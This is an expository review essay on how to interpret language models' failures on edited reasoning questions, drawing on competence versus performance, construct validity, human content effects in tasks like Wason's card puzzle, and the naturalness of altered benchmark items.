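In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between *competence*, the knowledge or ability someone has, and *performance*, how well they show it on a particular occasion. Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim". They also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, which overload their memory but contain no unfamiliar grammar. If they can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, they lack the knowledge.

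Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used examples from infants and chimpanzees to argue that researchers should look for obstacles that could have hidden a machine's abilities before they read much into its failure. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When an experiment only required them to look, they stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, so they did expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though signing doesn't require speech, which made it more likely that he lacked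 the capacity for it.

Firestone's main cases are image classifiers. Some of them confidently label a pattern of grey and black bars "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a few labels from the same list, people chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict, so part of the strange behaviour came from the answer format.

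Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction, doubting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. They define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, and describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it.

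The first is the auxiliary task demand, such as the long division in an edited bakery problem. The second is a limit on computation. An experimental model called Huginn can refine its internal state over repeated rounds before it answers. One test item described someone who was making lamps from glow sticks and jars and needed larger jars. Huginn had to say which were too big, the glow sticks or the jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who had allowed only a few rounds would have recorded a failure of common sense.

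The third obstacle, interference, matters most for the evidence of memorized methods. In small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a general method for adding can form while memorized answers are still present. The memorized answers keep the network's scores on new sums low until further training removes them. If large models work similarly, a model could have a sound method and still sometimes follow a memorized one. That could explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave the old answer to the edited seating problem and sometimes solved it. But the evidence for interference comes from tiny networks trained on a single kind of task, so interference in large language models remains a conjecture.

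### Harder and easier ways of asking

Developmental psychologists have found that extra task demands hurt younger children's performance most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the same is true of less capable language models. They tested four abilities, each in two formats, in 13 open models that had between one billion and 70 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text.

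| Ability | Harder format | Easier format | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits in a pattern | Find which of several given answers the model rates most probable | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Check whether the model rates the correct answer above the tempting one | Not significantly |
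| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next, then measure the probability of the right word | Measure that word's probability straight after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

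For the tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds:

gap = ln[*p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ)] − ln[*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ)]

Here *p*ₑ is the accuracy in the easier format and *p*ₕ the accuracy in the harder one. On this scale, a drop from 90% to 80% is as large as a drop from 60% to 40% (0.81 in both cases). Without this correction, the gap might seem to shrink in large models just because their scores were close to 100%.

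The gap generally narrowed as models grew, but not in every model family. It stayed roughly flat for the Pythia models on three of the four abilities, and for the OLMo models on grammar. Neither family scored much above chance on grammar in the harder format. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one OLMo model, taken during its training, on analogies and word prediction. On both, the easier format gave better results earlier in training.

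Guessing could explain part of the gap between writing and choosing. A model that picks at random between two answers is right half the time, while one that writes random text almost never is. A model with no ability would therefore show a gap, which would shrink as the model learned the task. This problem affects the first two rows of the table. It doesn't affect the grammar task, which offers two choices in both formats, or the word prediction task, which scores probabilities. Word prediction gives the clearest result of the four, but it is the task the models were trained to do and the furthest from reasoning.

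Hu and Frank concluded that extra demands can hide what smaller models can do, and that the size at which an ability seems to emerge depends partly on how researchers test for it. The results in *GSM-Symbolic* are consistent with this, since distractor clauses hurt Phi-3-mini far more than o1-preview. But weaker models should also do worse under the pattern-matching view, so these results don't favour either view.

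Their definition of a demand is informal and depends on what a test is for. In a test of arithmetic, they say, larger numbers make the task more difficult, while putting the sum in a story adds a demand. The bakery problem reverses these roles if it is meant to test whether a model can choose the right operations. The story is then central to the test, and the long division is the demand.

### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

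The best-known edits used to test language models in psychology are Tomer Ullman's from 2023. He altered stories about false beliefs, for example by making a container transparent, and models that had passed the standard versions failed. These stories test *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), one of the more careful accounts of what such failures mean, argues that much of the dispute comes from people asking different questions.

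When a person and a model each infer someone's mental state from an action, their answers can match even if they compute them differently. A multiplication table, for example, can give the same answers as a person who multiplies, at least for the numbers it contains, without multiplying anything. Hu and colleagues point out that most claims that models have a theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims to the contrary use edits to show that the computation differs, so both sets of results can be correct.

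Researchers care more about the computation behind a model's answers, which the answers reveal only indirectly. A model can be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while she is away, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually found there. Developers can also train a model on published failures until it passes them, without changing how it solves new ones, so a newer model's success on well-known edits is weaker evidence than its success on unpublished ones.

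A model can also fail an item because it lacks something other than the ability being tested. The story with the transparent container requires the reader to know what transparency implies and to combine that with what a character can see. A model that lacks this knowledge will fail even if it can reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because, as models improve, testers need more adversarial items to make them fail. Those items tend to be longer, with more characters to track or more unusual facts to combine, and each addition is something else the model can get wrong.

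They still think adversarial testing is broadly the right approach. They accept that when a model's mistakes could hurt someone, testers may want it to pass the strictest version of a test, however complex the situation. But a scientific test should isolate the ability being tested. They recommend that testers state the extra demands of each task, add control conditions that check whether models can meet them, and measure how well people do instead of assuming they score perfectly.

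### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives a general theory of this problem. It uses the term *construct* for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. In one example, which also applies to edited word problems, students get a mathematics test wrong because they misread the questions, so a low score no longer means what the testers thought it did.

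Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out important parts of the construct, as a benchmark made only of name swaps would, since it has no edits that change the answer. It can also measure something extra, which may help test takers (Messick called this irrelevant easiness) or hurt them (irrelevant difficulty). Annotation artifacts and memorized solutions make questions irrelevantly easy, and auxiliary demands make them irrelevantly difficult.

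Minimal edits are supposed to remove the easiness, but they can add difficulty at the same time. Let *A* be the score a model would get if only the intended ability counted, *E* the points it gains on the original questions from irrelevant easiness, and *D* the points it loses on the edited ones from irrelevant difficulty. If the edits remove all of the easiness, then:

original score = *A* + *E*

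edited score = *A* − *D*

drop = *E* + *D*

If a model's score falls from 90% to 70%, the score that reflects its ability could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The pattern-matching view attributes all 20 points to *E*, but the drop measures only the sum of *E* and any other effects.

In edited math problems, part of *D* can come from the new numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A template that fills its blanks at random can make the arithmetic harder without changing the wording. For GSM8K, the paper suggests asking for a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would calculate. A model could then get full credit on the harder bakery problem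 without doing the long division.

Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. They recommend adding reworded questions to GSM8K to test for known weaknesses. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

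It can be hard to decide what counts as "extra". Messick's example is communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader ability that some American educators called "mathematical power". Distractor clauses raise the same issue. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has failed at part of mathematical reasoning if that includes working out which facts matter. If mathematical reasoning means only carrying out the right operations once the relevant facts are clear, the clause tests an additional skill. Messick held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same drop in score could be good evidence that a model is unreliable when questions contain irrelevant details but poor evidence that it can't reason.

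Correlations across models could help settle what a set of edits measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to benchmarks the standard requirement that scores on tests of one ability should correlate with one another and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. If distractor clauses and new numbers both expose missing reasoning, the models whose scores drop most under one should also drop most under the other. If the drops under new numbers instead follow the models' scores in plain arithmetic, trouble with calculation is the more likely cause.

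### Can this view excuse any failure?

A defender of language models could blame every wrong answer on some obstacle and never admit that an ability is missing. Cronbach and Meehl answered a similar worry about psychological tests by writing that "Rationalization is not construct validation." They held that someone who claims a test measures a construct can't keep the claim when the results repeatedly go against it. The same standard should apply to someone who claims that a test has failed to measure one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, similarly holds that a failure is compatible with having an ability only if there is a plausible explanation for the failure that is better than the ability's absence.

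To meet this condition, the defender has to name the extra demand and predict that performance will recover without it. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original bakery problems and 70% with larger numbers, and the defender blames long division. If the model scores 88% when it only has to write the expression, not compute the answer, then long division explains most of the drop. If it scores 71%, the explanation has failed, and any new one needs its own test.

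Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where the prediction succeeded. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the people's practice may have done the same.

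The prediction can also fail. Firestone describes nine image networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. The images were simple, there were only two possible answers, and neither limits on the networks' vision nor the choice of labels could explain the errors. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that these networks probably did lack the ability.

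Some experiments on edited questions have checked whether a problem with the test explains a model's failure. If Llama3-8B failed only because the task was unclear, solved examples with distractors should have helped, but they didn't. If the short answer format was to blame for Claude Opus 4.5's drop in performance under word-level edits, letting it write out its reasoning should have removed most of the drop, but Romanou and colleagues found that the drop barely shrank. These results count against those two explanations, but they don't rule out other problems with the tests.

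Restoring a model's performance by changing a test does not by itself show that the test was at fault, because the change may have removed what the test was meant to measure. Deleting a distractor clause, for example, would raise most models' scores without showing whether they can recognize irrelevant facts. Millière and Rathkopf therefore count something as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. An experiment can check the first condition, but the second depends on how researchers define the ability, which they should do before they see the results.

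People who define competence differently can read the same failure in opposite ways. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines competence to include stable results across equivalent versions of a problem. The problems are chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. On chains of length up to 128, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 got at least 94.0% of the original versions right, and in at least 87.9% of the pairs they got both versions right or both wrong. At a length of 1,024, their accuracy on the originals was about 77%, but the results matched in only about 67% of the pairs. By the paper's standard, the models lack full competence at the task. Someone who follows Chomsky might compare the long chains to deeply nested sentences, which people can fail to understand even though they know the grammar. To support this comparison, they would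 have to show that the answers become stable again when the model has some way to keep track of the order.

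## The view that people are sensitive to small edits too

A third view holds that small edits that change a model's answer, such as a swapped noun, would fool most people too. It accepts that models make content-sensitive errors and that many of these are real failures, not flaws in the test. On this view, though, people make the same kind of error, so the errors can't show that models lack something human reasoners have. Mirzadeh and colleagues allowed for human slips on grade-school arithmetic but thought them very rare. Rare slips would give this view little support, because it requires human errors that depend on a question's content and recur when people see the question again.

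### Content effects in logic

The best-known human example is a card puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, someone must turn over the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks it. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the rule allows any letter on its back. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) recount in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* that only five of the first 128 students solved the puzzle, and 46% chose the A and the 4. Some still insisted that the 7 was unnecessary after they had turned it over and found an A.

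People do better when the rule is about something familiar. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments. Among the four standard answers, the correct one made up 19% of responses for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules such as one about destinations and means of transport, and 64% for rules about what is permitted, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. The last figure overstates the effect of content, because those versions also change the task from testing whether the rule is true to finding possible rule-breakers.

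People also judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. If all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, but people often accept the argument. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", the argument concludes that some students are professors, and people are much less likely to accept it. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that people reason more accurately when what they know about the world supports the correct inference.

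In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on three kinds of newly written problems. In the simplest, they had to say what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models did well, and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, both tended to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. Realistic rules also helped both on Wason's puzzle, although for two of the models the advantage was only marginally significant. Even among arguments of one type, models tended to do worse on the ones that people did worse on.

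A believable conclusion could make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or it could just make them more likely to answer "valid". Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss an earlier finding that the apparent drop in people's ability to tell them apart may be an artifact of unsuitable statistical methods. If so, the errors would come from a bias toward answering "valid" and would be weaker evidence that content interferes with the reasoning itself.

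### Everyday scenarios

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for content effects in ordinary situations. They wrote 433 short scenarios in 11 categories. Some ask whether an action moves an object or changes its state, and others ask about positions, compass directions, or what is in front of or behind someone. Each scenario has a blank, which hides either the outcome or its cause, and two options to fill it. In January 2025, 142 people recruited online answered 55 scenarios each. The researchers also tested 46 models.

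On average, people chose the answer in the key 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Some small changes had large effects on people:

| Scenario | Answer in the key | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove, and Ali turns on the stove | The soup gets warmer | 85% |
| Soup is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove | The soup gets colder | 31% |
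| Ali turns on the stove and the soup gets colder. Where was it? | On the table | 95% |
| Ali is behind a wagon and pushes on it | The wagon moves | 100% |
| Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it | The wagon doesn't move | 25% |
| A box is north of Ali, who turns around | The box is still north | 65% |
| Milwaukee is north of Ali, who turns around | Milwaukee is still north | 50% |

Each participant saw only about an eighth of the scenarios, so the two soup figures come mostly from different people. They still imply that individuals are inconsistent. If both percentages hold for the same population, the share of people who would get the stove version right and the table version wrong is at least

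0.85 − 0.31 = 0.54

The evidence is weaker for the pair that Studdiford and Lupyan use to introduce their argument. In that pair, either Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. Turning around doesn't change what is north of someone. They suggest that a city brings to mind a map with fixed compass directions, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely use compass directions. People did score higher on compass scenarios about distant places than on those about nearby objects, but only by 64% to 58%, and the two categories also differ in other ways. In the table, people did better on the box scenario than on the Milwaukee one, though with about 18 answers per scenario that gap could be chance. People also scored lower on "left" and "behind" scenarios with nearby objects (67%) than with distant places (75%), although the explanation implies that nearby objects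 should make those scenarios easier.

A follow-up experiment came closer to a pure minimal edit by putting 16 different nouns into each of six scenarios. When the coffee was on the table and the stove was on, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. The "true reasoner" of Mirzadeh and colleagues would always solve both versions if it solved either. Little more than 1% of the people who got the coffee right could also have got the stew right.

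To check whether people were guessing or not paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70. Questions that participants answered incorrectly came up again later, and participants then had to justify their choice in writing. Scores on the two presentations had a correlation of 0.60, and people often defended the same wrong answer. This rules out pure guessing, though the correlation is still consistent with a good deal of carelessness.

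The models had trouble with many of the same scenarios as people. The closest match to people was gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google that scored only 61%. Across the 22 combinations of category and type of blank, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. When only the noun changed, the correlation was 0.40, so the model's results accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's (0.40²). The resemblance was therefore much stronger across broad kinds of problem than across small edits.

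### What makes the models' answers humanlike

Similar scores can't show how a model reached its answers, so Studdiford and Lupyan also intervened inside the models. They worked with *attention heads*, which carry information between different positions in a text, and which they also loosely call neurons. For each scenario, they wrote three edits that changed the correct answer, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed only the content, such as "painting" to "vase". They then ran the model on the original scenario but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on an edited version. The effect of the swap is

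Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the swapped head)

where LD is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the wrong one. A head counts as content-sensitive if swaps from the noun edits have a larger effect than swaps from the answer-changing edits, and as structure-sensitive if the reverse is true.

Both kinds of head helped predict which scenarios people would find hard, but the content-sensitive heads were better predictors. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off increasing numbers of heads. Across 15 models, the correlation with human accuracy was about 0.14 lower after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing structure-sensitive ones, and about 0.12 lower than after removing random heads. In gemma-4-12b, removing structure-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance to people less than removing random heads did. The researchers conclude that the models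 answer like people because they match patterns. They don't deny that models also represent abstract structure, since they found heads that respond to it, or that people can reason abstractly when they step back from a problem.

The lost resemblance could have other explanations. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt everything later layers do, and the random heads were not matched for layer. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, which suggests some general damage. The result also follows partly from the method, because if human scores vary with the nouns, a model needs the heads that respond to nouns to reproduce that variation.

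### Are the people wrong?

Some of the human errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. In one scenario, a painting is to Ali's left and someone moves it left. The answer marked correct is that the painting is now to Ali's right, and only 30% of people agreed. In another scenario, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close by, and the answer marked correct is that the ball is still close. Fewer than 10% chose that answer, and the rest may have pictured a longer throw.

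The soup is a subtler case because the instructions asked for the *most likely* word, and people who read that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali meant to heat the soup. The assumption is even more natural for stew, which people usually cook on a stove, than for coffee, which they often leave on a table to cool. The noun would then be relevant, because it would affect which story is more plausible. The retest can't settle this, because someone with a sensible reason for disagreeing with the key will give the same answer twice and be able to defend it.

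Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked which option was more likely, not which was certain. But if people were right about the stew, a model that also says it gets warmer would share their expectation, and neither its answer nor theirs would be evidence of poor reasoning. This defence is weaker for other scenarios. If Milwaukee is east of Ali and Ali turns around, Milwaukee is still east, but only a third of people said so.

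### Where people and models differ

If content-sensitive errors were an unavoidable part of reasoning, better reasoners should still make them. But in the everyday scenarios, the best-performing models resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote more reasoning for the scenarios that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers accounted for the category and another model's scores.

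People and models also made different mistakes on Wason's puzzle. Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so random choices would be right one time in six. People did no better than that overall, and the larger models generally did better than people. People most often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, like the A and the 4. Models made this mistake less often but were more likely to include a card like the K, which has no bearing on the rule. The mix of model errors depended somewhat on the scoring method.

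Extra thinking helped people and models on different versions of the task. The slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Strong models that wrote out their reasoning improved on arbitrary and nonsense rules, which people found hardest.

The clearest contrast comes from the *cognitive reflection test*, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the price of the chair and the coat. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) edited three sets of such problems so that the wording stayed similar but the original method no longer worked. They gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, and told the models to think step by step.

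| Original problem | Edited problem | Models' average accuracy | Model errors that reused the original method | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the prices of two items | Find a distance when two routes share a stretch | 99.1% → 1.5% | 95.9% | Accuracy fell by 14% |
| People work together, so more people make more | People walk together, so their number doesn't matter | 73.3% → 27.5% | 52.8% | Easier |
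| A virus doubles every day | A virus grows by the same amount every day | 86.8% → 12.5% | 51.4% | Easier |

In two of the three sets, the edit made the problems easier for people and harder for the models. If both had struggled with the same content, the edit should have moved their scores in the same direction. Fascendini and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested newer models on riddles. In Ma's study, o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, averaged only 10.0% on the edited problems.

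Ma and colleagues also changed only the numbers in the virus problems, so that the original method still worked. The five models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.1% when all three numbers changed, while people's did not fall significantly. More than 90% of the models' errors involved wrong steps, whereas 82.1% of people's were miscalculations. o1-preview did about as well on this test as before, so changing the numbers no longer caused it trouble, but it still tended to use the familiar method on problems where that method didn't work.

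The human data in this comparison are limited. The participants were five researchers from the same laboratory, and each answered a different fifth of the problems, so only one person attempted each problem. Because they were researchers and had to write out their working, they should do better than online participants choosing between two options. As with the riddles, people and models may have differed in how well they knew the originals.

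### Similar errors and the human standard

Even if human and model errors matched closely, Lampinen and colleagues describe two possible causes. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may be copying human mistakes. A model could do this just by predicting what people would say, and we would learn little from its errors about how people think. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned from the same world that familiar, believable things are usually true, which is a useful habit that fails on unusual problems. They may still carry out the reasoning differently. To separate the two explanations, they suggest changing what models learn from and seeing which changes remove the content effects. If the effects persisted in a model whose training text contained no such human errors, copying could not explain them.

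Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on the models, which provides causal evidence about them, but they could not do the same to participants' brains. Their evidence about people is the pattern of errors and the fact that activity in certain attention heads predicts it. This makes pattern matching a plausible account of everyday human reasoning. However, a person could produce the same pattern by working out each answer from an abstract model of the situation but filling in unstated details differently for coffee and stew.

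Whether a person's answer counts as an error also depends on the standard used to judge it. The usual scoring of Wason's puzzle takes the rule as a strict logical statement about four cards. As *From is to ought, and back* explains, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater instead interpreted it as a claim about how likely an even number is, given a vowel. On that interpretation, turning over the 4 can be a reasonable way to gather evidence. A tester who accepts this defence for people has to accept it for a model that makes the same choice.

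If most people fail an edited question for the same reason as a model, the model's failure can't show that it lacks an ability people have. But an average human score can hide large differences between people, and it depends on who took the test and how hard they tried. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solve the abstract version of Wason's puzzle less than half the time, according to earlier work that Lampinen and colleagues cite. A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and the same chance to write out their working, and would check how familiar each was with the originals. The same applies to human results on altered false-belief stories and puzzles with rearranged alphabets.

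The average human score matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. A pharmacist who uses one to check doses needs it to give the right answer when the drug's name changes, however many people the new name would mislead. The right comparison for that purpose is with a careful specialist who has time to check, so the 71% that online participants scored on Ali's soup and wagons doesn't excuse a model's errors.

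## Do edited questions still read as natural?

An edit can make a question unnatural in its language, in the situation it describes or in the details it includes, and a grammar checker would catch only the first kind of problem. A program that replaces words in Maya's problem with supposed synonyms might produce "She packs the coils into pouches of 3", which is bad English. If a template prices Maya's rolls at $900 each, the grammar is fine but the situation is absurd. If a tester adds "Six of the rolls are slightly darker than the rest", the language and the situation are both ordinary, but someone who only wanted to know the number of bags would have no reason to mention it.

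### Edits that damage the wording

The largest study of how people see edited text examined *adversarial attacks*, programs that swap words in a text until a classifier changes its answer. The swaps are supposed to preserve the text's meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 adults judge more than 3,000 short reviews of films and services. Some reviews were originals, and nine attacks on a small classifier had altered the rest. Participants labelled each review positive or negative, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and rated its grammar and clarity.

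| Participants' judgements | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same label as the answer key | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants disagreed with the key on 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Agreement was only 55%, close to chance, for the BAE and CLARE attacks, but 87.5% for IGA, about as high as for the originals. People still suspected that 59% of IGA's texts had been altered, so an edited text can have a correct key and still look wrong. When participants knew how many words an attack had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words.

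John Morris and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, in a smaller study of two attacks. When they applied stricter checks on meaning and grammar, the attacks fooled the classifiers far less often. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from edits that changed the meaning of the text or broke its grammar.

Those attacks worked on models from before 2021, and testers now usually have a large language model write their edits. People rate these edits much more highly, though few studies directly measure whether they sound natural. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged 91.3% of a model's edits to research papers plausible and 79.4% minimal. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a model and a human expert each altered answers to 20 questions. Evaluators, who weren't told which was which, mostly rated the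 two as equally good.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo edit passages and questions for two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, which is about negation. Sixteen language researchers judged how well these edits and human ones followed the tests' guidelines. They accepted 77% of the model's paraphrases as valid, compared with 65% of those by the original crowd workers. However, the model-written versions were easier for most of the models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini got every version of a CondaQA question right in 52% of the model-written sets and 42% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that the human writers strayed from the guidelines in creative ways that also made their questions harder.

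Another solution is to use edits that people made for reasons other than testing models. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the passages in nine Wikipedia-based reading tests with later revisions of the same paragraphs. The scores of BERT and similar older models fell by less than 2%. On harder tests, 13 newer open models lost more, with average drops ranging from 3.9% on BoolQ to 22.2% on DROP.

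Unnatural wording can't fully explain drops like these, because ordinary editors wrote the changes. But the DROP figure may be too high. Wu and colleagues kept an edited passage if the original answer still appeared in it. DROP questions often require counting or subtraction, so an editor who corrected a figure could have changed the right answer even though the old one still appeared in the passage. Human readers confirmed that 86% of 210 sampled failures were fair, but these came from SQuAD, a simpler test whose answers are phrases in the passage.

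### Odd situations

Distractor clauses can be grammatical and still out of place. GSM-IC, a 2023 set of grade-school math problems, uses fixed templates to add details such as a person's height or shoe size. *DIMSUM* (2025) tests whether knowing how the sentences of a problem relate helps models solve it. It left out GSM-IC because details like a brother's shoe size made the text awkward or even incoherent. Another collection has a similarly awkward question, in which a pet store sells 45 cats while its humidity rises from 50% to 70%.

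Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* that such oddities make a problem too easy, since nobody would use the humidity to count cats, and a model could learn that humidity never matters. Two other results support this. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning didn't make models significantly less accurate at counting a few objects when the distracting remarks were about unrelated subjects such as cognitive biases. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that models wrote more and were less accurate the more closely an irrelevant text resembled the question.

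To get more natural distractors, Yang, Li and their colleagues told a model to write only about things already in the story, without new background or giveaways such as "but he doesn't buy any". In one resulting problem, Albert buys large and small pizzas, and the text also includes the number of slices in a medium pizza. In the example they gave the model to imitate, a restaurant adds a $5 service fee to bills over $26, but the bill comes to $25. These read well because menus and fee rules cover more cases than any one customer needs, so a number the solver should not use still has a reason to be there.

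### Numbers that nobody would mention

Oliver's problem has no such reason to mention the small kiwis. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand one another by assuming that speakers cooperate, which includes being relevant (his *maxim of relation*). *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) pairs this maxim with Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's principle that listeners presume a remark is worth the effort of processing it. If a remark seems pointless, listeners look for an interpretation that gives it a point. Someone who hears that five of the kiwis were a bit small may conclude that those five don't count.

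Workbooks make this inference stronger because most of their problems contain only the numbers a solver needs. Let *u* be the share of numbers in such problems that are needed. For a particular number, the odds that the writer meant the solver to use it are

odds = [*u* / (1 − *u*)] × [P(this remark | needed) / P(this remark | not needed)]

If 98% of the numbers in a book are needed, the first factor is 49, so the remark would have to be 49 times as typical of a distractor as of a needed fact before a reader should be undecided. In a book where half the numbers are distractors, the first factor is 1, and the reader can go by the remark alone. The same sentence about kiwis could therefore justify different answers in the two books.

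The argument is a better excuse for some errors than for others. Even if a cooperative writer included a number for a reason, the reader still has to find a sensible use for it. Leaving out undersized fruit is sensible, but charging Liam last year's prices for this year's school supplies, as o1-preview did, is not.

Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*. Their Communicative Math Hypothesis is that people write mathematics for other people, so the way they write it carries information beyond its logical content. For instance, 3*x* + 9 and 3(*x* + 3) are equal, but a writer who chooses one may be drawing attention to something. They suggest that some of what researchers call brittleness, including models' sensitivity to extraneous information, may be sensitivity to these signals.

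In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote a word problem to match an equation, then had to recover the equation from the problem. Each equation also had an equivalent reversed form. Over five sets of 200 pairs, GPT-4o recovered the equation in its original order 52% of the time and in the reversed order only 0.2% of the time. The word problems therefore contained traces of the equation's original order, even though that order doesn't affect the answer.

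The second experiment built on a study by Mirin and Dawkins, who showed expert mathematicians rules and proofs in unusual orders and recorded whether they felt something was off. Boguraev and colleagues took the ten examples from that study and measured how likely every possible order of the expressions was under four small open models. The usual order was clearly more likely in nine of the ten examples. This generally held when the researchers reworded the proofs or replaced the variables with emojis, so memorized text can't fully explain the result.

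These experiments make it plausible that models pick up the habits of people who write mathematics. But neither included a distractor clause, and a preference for familiar orders doesn't show that a model can work out why a writer mentioned small kiwis. A model could also have learned, without representing anyone's intentions, that the numbers in word problems usually get used.

### How pupils handle extra numbers

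Many pupils seem to learn such a habit. Boguraev and colleagues cite research in mathematics education that found that children who struggle with word problems often rely on keywords. For example, a child may learn to add all the numbers whenever a problem contains "in total". This takes less effort than understanding the problem but leads to more mistakes. Students who picture the situation before planning a calculation solve more problems.

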